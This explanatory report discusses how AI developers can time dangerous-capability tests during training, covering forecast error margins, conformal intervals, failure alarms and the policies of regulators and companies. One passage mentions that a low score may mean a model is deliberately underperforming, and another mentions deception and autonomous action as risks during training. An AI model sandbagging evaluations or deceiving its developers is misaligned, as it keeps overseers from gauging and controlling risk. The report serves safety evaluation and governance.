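The same rule can be written as a safety margin. A 3.3% chance corresponds to a forecast 1.83 standard deviations below the threshold. If the forecast error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the developer should test whenever the forecast is above 40.8%, and if it has a standard deviation of 3 points, the cut-off is 44.5%. Using the same margin every time assumes that this standard deviation stays constant.

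If training continues during a two-week test, the relevant forecast is for the checkpoint that will exist when the results arrive. Suppose that forecast is a score of 46%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The chance that the score is over the threshold is then 28%, about five times the chance for the next checkpoint.

### Setting the width from past errors

The standard deviation should come from past forecast errors, because the uncertainty that curve-fitting software reports usually leaves out the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. But a small number of past errors gives only a rough estimate. If ten independent errors give an estimated standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 3.5 to 8.8. The chance of crossing in the example could then be from 1% to 18%.

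Split-conformal intervals avoid the assumption of a normal distribution. The developer fits the forecasting method to one set of runs, applies it to a second set with known outcomes, and sorts the sizes of the $n$ errors from smallest to largest. For an interval with coverage $1 - \alpha$, the developer takes the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and extends the new forecast by that amount in both directions. With 19 past errors and a target of 90%, $k$ is 18. If the past errors and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th past error.

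For a threshold, only outcomes above the forecast matter, so the developer should sort the signed errors (outcome minus forecast). Suppose none of 19 past outcomes was 8 or more points above its forecast. The next error still has a 1 in 20 chance of being larger than all of them, and the record doesn't show how much larger, so the developer can't rule out a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. That is above the break-even point. To justify skipping the test without assuming a distribution, the developer would need at least 30 past forecasts with no error that large, or 300 at a cost ratio of 300. Those forecasts should also have the same horizon as the new one and come from different runs. Few developers can meet these requirements for a new safety test.

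Intervals can also be too wide, which leads to unnecessary tests. When Zhao and colleagues had their trained forecaster write its percentiles as text, ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 89 to 93%. Training a separate part of the network to produce the percentiles brought coverage to 79% but increased the error of the central forecast by 4 to 17%.

### When training enters a new stage

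The guarantee behind split-conformal intervals doesn't hold if the new error comes from a different distribution than the earlier errors, and a new training stage often changes the distribution. In Tea Leaves, LC-PFN's mean error on Marin's runs was 0.252 nats in pretraining and 0.037 in fine-tuning, so intervals based on the pretraining errors would be about seven times too wide for fine-tuning.

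Intervals that are too narrow are more dangerous than intervals that are too wide. In the sycophancy study, Olmo 3's score rose by 0.35 early in midtraining. If its score had changed by no more than 0.05 between earlier checkpoints, an interval based on the errors from predicting that each score would equal the previous one would have missed the new score by a wide margin.

A developer should therefore keep a separate record of forecast errors for each stage, using earlier runs that went through the same stage. If there are none, it is safer to test soon after the stage begins, whatever the forecast. The 90% intervals are almost certainly too narrow if three of the first five outcomes fall outside them, since independent forecasts with correct coverage would miss that often less than 1% of the time.

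### Alarms for failing runs

Developers also want a warning when a run is about to break down. To test whether a training log can provide one, Zhao and colleagues matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy runs from the same source. The failures included jumps in the loss that did not reverse, collapses in reward, invalid numbers in the log, and sharp rises in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

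In the first experiment, each monitor was given a stretch of the log covering 10% of the planned run. The stretch ended before the failure, with a gap of 2%, 5% or 10% of the run. The logs of the matched healthy runs ended at the same point. The table gives each monitor's AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Monitor | 2% before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
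| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Decision trees on curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

LC-PFN did no better than chance, although it is one of the best methods for forecasting loss. Its risk score was the largest deterioration that its central forecast predicted, and a method that has learned the shape of normal curves rarely predicts a collapse. The most recent data were the most useful. Two percent before the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.73 to 0.74 with the latest 10% of the log, but only 0.53 to 0.56 with the first 10% or the settings alone.

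The second experiment was closer to real monitoring. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points and could raise one alarm, with its threshold set to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. The decision trees caught 41% of the failures (95% interval 32 to 51%), and the language models caught 22 to 36%. An alarm that went off in a random fifth of runs would catch about 20%. A simple limit on KL divergence caught 51%, but 38 of the 100 runs had been labelled as failures using a KL criterion, so that monitor was partly measuring the same quantity used to define failure.

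These alarms are too unreliable to stop runs automatically. Stopping at every alarm from the decision trees would have saved an average of 20% of the planned training per failing run, but cut an average of 17% from each healthy run. Over the whole test, this would have saved the equivalent of 20 full runs and lost the equivalent of 34. If all training costs the same and the lost part of a healthy run is worth what it costs, automatic stopping saves more than it loses only when more than about 46% of runs fail. In a project where 5% fail, roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. It makes more sense to respond to an alarm by saving a checkpoint and having someone inspect the run.

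The reasons given for an alarm may help with that inspection. Zhao and colleagues examined 90 alarms and found that the reasons included the run's settings in 77% of the false alarms and 50% of the correct early ones. The reasons for the correct early alarms more often included the shape of the curve or the size of the gradients.

### What companies and regulators require

The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as relying mainly on monitoring and caution. Some run inexpensive benchmarks throughout training, or measure how well the model predicts specialised scientific text, and test more thoroughly if the results jump. An unexpectedly low score can also call for a closer look, since the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Many developers may also decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a set increase in performance or a set period of time,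 even if the model seems far from a dangerous threshold.

When to test depends on the risk. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to the model, so developers can test for it close to release. But autonomous action, deception and theft of the model by a sophisticated attacker could cause harm during training. The Forum's report says that methods for judging a final model from nearby checkpoints are not yet reliable, and advises treating projections of future ability as indicative only.

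The EU Code of Practice gives forecasts a larger role. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to run light evaluations throughout a model's life at "trigger points", which they choose and justify themselves and can define by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. They must carry out a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

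Two other provisions of the Code depend on forecasts. A company must act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable. Its safety margin must also allow for improvements after the assessment and for uncertainty in the assessment. The Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example, and a record of past forecast errors would be direct evidence of that accuracy. But these provisions set no probability at which a company must act, so two companies with the same 5.5% forecast could reach different decisions.

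Anthropic's early policy included a numerical margin called a "6x scaling buffer". A model that passed the tests was meant to stay below the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. It lacked techniques to predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after completing one round three days late and deciding that the shorter interval encouraged rushed work.

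The first policy made good timing especially important. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Keeping that promise required some idea of how close that level was.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed. The sections on risk reports include neither a testing interval during training nor a numerical forecast of when a model will cross a threshold. However, under one threshold, Anthropic can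 treat AI research as dangerously automated if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. The policy doesn't specify how certain that expectation must be.

There is less evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process common to the plans that these two companies and Anthropic had published by then. A developer identifies precursor abilities that should appear before a dangerous one and tests for them. If they appear, it stops development or deployment until it has taken precautions. The Forum describes capability tests as having a similar role in all its members' frameworks. Neither source reports a numerical forecast by OpenAI or Google DeepMind. However, the Forum's examples date from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two sources don't show what the companies' current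 rules require.

### Whether precursors appear early enough

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that testing for precursors works only if the precursor appears long enough before the dangerous ability during training. They argue that no method can predict how long this gap will be, or whether there will be one. Both abilities might depend on the same underlying change and appear together. A model might also develop the dangerous ability without ever showing the precursor, if the precursor isn't necessary for it.

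A simple calculation shows how long the gap must be. Suppose a precursor appears at compute $C$ and the dangerous ability at $gC$. The developer tests each time compute has grown by a factor of $r$, and training increases compute by a further factor of $m$ while the test is under way. The developer is certain to get the result in time only if

$$g > r \times m.$$

If the dangerous ability needs 1.5 times as much compute as the precursor, testing at every doubling of compute will catch the precursor before the dangerous ability appears about 58% of the time, even if training pauses for each test. This assumes that the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests on a logarithmic scale. With a ratio of 1.19, which is typical of Howe's small models, the figure is 25%. Testing after every 20% increase in compute would always catch the precursor in time when the ratio is 1.5,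 provided that compute grows by less than 25% during the test.

The best reply to the objection is to take smaller steps. The Forum reports that developers who increase capabilities in small, planned increments, or monitor them carefully, typically face fewer unexpected jumps. In the formula, more frequent testing reduces $r$, and pausing training during a test reduces $m$ to 1. This helps if there is a short gap between the appearance of the two abilities, but not if they appear together. Anthropic's difficulty with its scaling buffer suggests developers can't yet measure the gap reliably.

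A developer could measure the gap in completed runs and use those measurements to forecast the gap in the next run. With gaps from 19 comparable runs, the next gap would have a 1 in 20 chance of being shorter than all of them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers will have time to build such a record, because there may be few generations of models before dangerous ones arrive. They still think developers should probably run the tests, but they would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind any claim of safety, and to halt development if outside experts found the justification inadequate.
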